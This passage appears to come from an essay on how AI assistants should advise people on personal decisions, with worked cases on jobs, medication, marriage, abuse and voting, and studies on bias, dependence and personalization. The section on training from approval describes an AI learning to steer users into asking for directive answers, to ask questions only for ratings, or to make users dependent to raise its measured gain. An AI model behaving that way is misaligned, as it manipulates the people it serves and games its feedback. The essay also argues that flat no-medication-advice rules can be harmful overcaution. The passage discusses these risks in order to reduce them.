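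4. Choose the reply. If it knows enough, it should give a recommendation with reasons. If it knows the facts but can't learn the values, it should make the recommendation conditional. If the answer depends on a commitment that only the person can make, it should say so and keep helping them think.
5. State what would change the recommendation.
6. Leave refusal easy, by giving the best case for the other option and helping just as willingly if the person chooses it.

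For the job offer, the assistant might say, "I'd decline. You've said you'd never forgive yourself for being far away if your father got worse, and rent would take half the raise. I'd accept if they'd let you work from home most of the week. The new job is a real step up, so if you want it anyway, I'll help you plan the visits."

The AI has to repeat the first step for each new kind of decision, because a person who lets it book their flights hasn't asked it to decide where they should live. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults about handing over tasks in nine areas of life. They were more willing to hand over travel and communication than health or professional matters, and less willing when they feared losing personal fulfilment. Many wanted the AI to do much of the work while they kept the final say.

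An AI that always asks reflective questions isn't necessarily the safer choice. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) tested 3,793 adults on problems designed to bring out common biases, with either ordinary AI advice, AI advice that encouraged reflection, or no AI. AI could reduce the biases, but the effect depended on how the AI was designed and which bias was being tested.

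### Four harder questions

An AI assistant can recommend a next step even when it can't judge the whole decision. Suppose a woman has taken an antidepressant for eight months, feels well and asks whether to stop. The AI doesn't know her history, so it can't say whether she should come off the drug. But stopping suddenly can cause withdrawal symptoms, so it can firmly advise her to keep taking it for now and to ask her doctor about reducing the dose gradually.

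A flat rule, which some developers may prefer, can prevent an AI from giving advice that someone urgently needs. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) used an AI to edit people's advice and instructed it never to advise starting, stopping or changing medication. That rule would do no harm in the woman's case. But if a man's lips and tongue start to swell after his first antibiotic tablet and he asks whether to take the next one, an AI should tell him not to take it and to call an ambulance. The rule would forbid the AI from telling him not to take the tablet.

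Suppose a user describes months of arguments with her husband and asks whether to leave him. The AI has heard only her side, so it may be no better placed to judge than she is. It can ask her how he would describe the arguments. If she feels safe and both of them are willing, it might recommend trying couples therapy for three months and then deciding. If he refuses to go or nothing changes, that favours separating. A developer can also make the AI less likely to side with her. Stanford reports that telling a model to begin its answer with "wait a minute" made it more critical.

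The AI should answer differently if she says he has hit her. It still has only her side of the story, but a safety plan would do little harm if she has exaggerated, while a neutral reply could leave her in danger if her account is true. The AI should say that she should leave. How and when to leave is a separate question, because leaving can provoke more violence. NYU's *AI advice in the real world* argues that advice in such situations has to fit the person's circumstances and lead to safe, feasible actions. The AI should ask whether she is safe now and whether he can read her phone, and recommend planning her departure with a domestic violence service.

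A third user asks whom to vote for. The AI should not name a candidate on its own judgement, because the answer depends on political commitments that its knowledge doesn't settle, and its developer may have a stake in the result. Those are two of the conditions under which withholding a recommendation is respectful rather than a way of avoiding responsibility. The AI can still compare the candidates on the issues he cares about. If he says he cares only about restoring the local bus service and one candidate has promised to do that, the AI should tell him which one.

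The fourth user asks every morning what to do that day. Some people with depression or a brain injury may find this very helpful and not want to stop, so the AI shouldn't treat the habit itself as a problem. It can occasionally ask whether the arrangement still suits the user. If the user wants to rely on the AI less, it can ask for their own plan first and then comment.

The formula would be a bad guide here. If the user gets worse at planning through lack of practice, *q* falls and the gain from each recommendation rises. An AI that tried to maximise this gain could increase it by making the user dependent. Studies of single conversations can't rule out such slow effects. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) found that people who discussed emotional issues with an AI for a month had slightly worse emotional health than those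 who discussed politics, but found no such difference after one conversation.

### One adviser for millions of people

A popular chatbot could push millions of people in the same direction, while a friend with odd views about careers influences only a few. Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Growth First, Care Second?*, had three models choose between two options in each of 5,728 dilemmas from Reddit. All three favoured options that served exploration and growth over those that served benevolence and connection. But Chen and colleagues didn't compare these choices with the ones people make, so the models may favour growth no more strongly than a typical friend would.

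A good average could hide this kind of bias. Suppose half the people with job offers should move and half should stay, and the AI is right for 90% of those who should move and 50% of those who should stay. Its overall accuracy is 70%, so the average gain is still 7.5. But those who should move gain 22.5 on average, while those who should stay lose 7.5.

Shared errors can also add up. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) describes Kleinberg and Raghavan's result that many decision makers who adopt the same algorithm can end up worse off overall, even if it beats every alternative each of them has. But *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) concludes that considerations of agency count partly for and partly against using a single algorithm.

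Telling chatbots not to recommend anything wouldn't stop them from influencing people, because the non-directive ones that Rahman and colleagues tested all shifted people's values in the same direction. Developers could instead check that the advice depends on the user, by describing the same job offer many times, changing only how much the person cares about living near their father, and seeing whether the recommendation changes when it should. They should also ask both "Should I take it?" and "Should I turn it down?" *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* found that most models leaned towards answering "no" in moral dilemmas, so rewording the question could reverse their advice.

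### Wishes that training could exploit

The procedure begins with what the person says they want, but training an AI on users' approval could make those statements less reliable. If users reward confident answers, the AI may learn to get people to request them, perhaps by asking "Shall I just tell you what to do?" when someone is tired. Users already tend to give higher ratings to conversations with more potential for disempowerment.

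An AI trained on approval could also learn to ask questions because people like them, whether or not it uses the replies. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, people who had answered questions felt better understood and more satisfied, even though they checked the AI's answers less. Forethought's test for challenging how someone sees a decision is whether they would thank the AI "either now or in hindsight". The "now" half has the same weakness, because an AI could learn to challenge people in ways that earn immediate thanks, whether or not it helps them.

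A developer could reduce the risk by asking some users weeks later whether they stand by the decision and the way they made it, and by giving those answers more weight than immediate ratings. The AI should treat "just tell me" as permission to be directive about one decision, and not store it as a lasting preference.

### People with nobody else to ask

Whether it is safest for an AI to refer someone to a professional depends on whether they will see one. Suppose a financial adviser would be right 85% of the time. A recommendation from the AI at *p* = 0.7 loses 11.25 for someone who would otherwise see the adviser, but gains 7.5 for someone who would otherwise decide alone. An AI should therefore ask whether the person can get professional help before assuming a referral is useful.

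In personal finance, people may well do better with AI advice than on their own. MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* reports that following AI advice would bring people's saving, spending and investing closer to what standard economic models recommend. The advice was weaker on adjusting spending after a change in income and on drawing down savings in retirement. Stanford GSB, describing research by the same team, reports that the quality of the advice varied substantially with how people wrote their questions. Someone who can't afford an adviser may not know which details to include, so the AI has to ask for them.

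### Guessing who the user is

An AI may also think it knows someone better than it does. If it believes *p* is 0.8 when *p* is really 0.5, it will expect a gain of 15 but cause a loss of 7.5. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 imaginary users and set them tasks such as choosing a birthday gift or describing the user's flat. On average, 42% of the models' claims about the users were based on stereotypes or had no basis.

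Some of the tasks practically required invention, such as describing a stranger's flat from three facts. The rate was 59% for the most imaginative tasks and 27% even for the most concrete ones. The models' own estimates of how much they had invented were little help in choosing between them, because the models that reported the least tended to have invented the most, though this pattern is uncertain with only 12 models. A model's review of its own claims was more useful for finding doubtful ones.

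Before recommending anything, an AI should separate what the person has said from what it has guessed. It might say, "You've told me your father is ill. I'm assuming your partner could find work there." If the assumption is wrong, the person can say so before it affects the advice.
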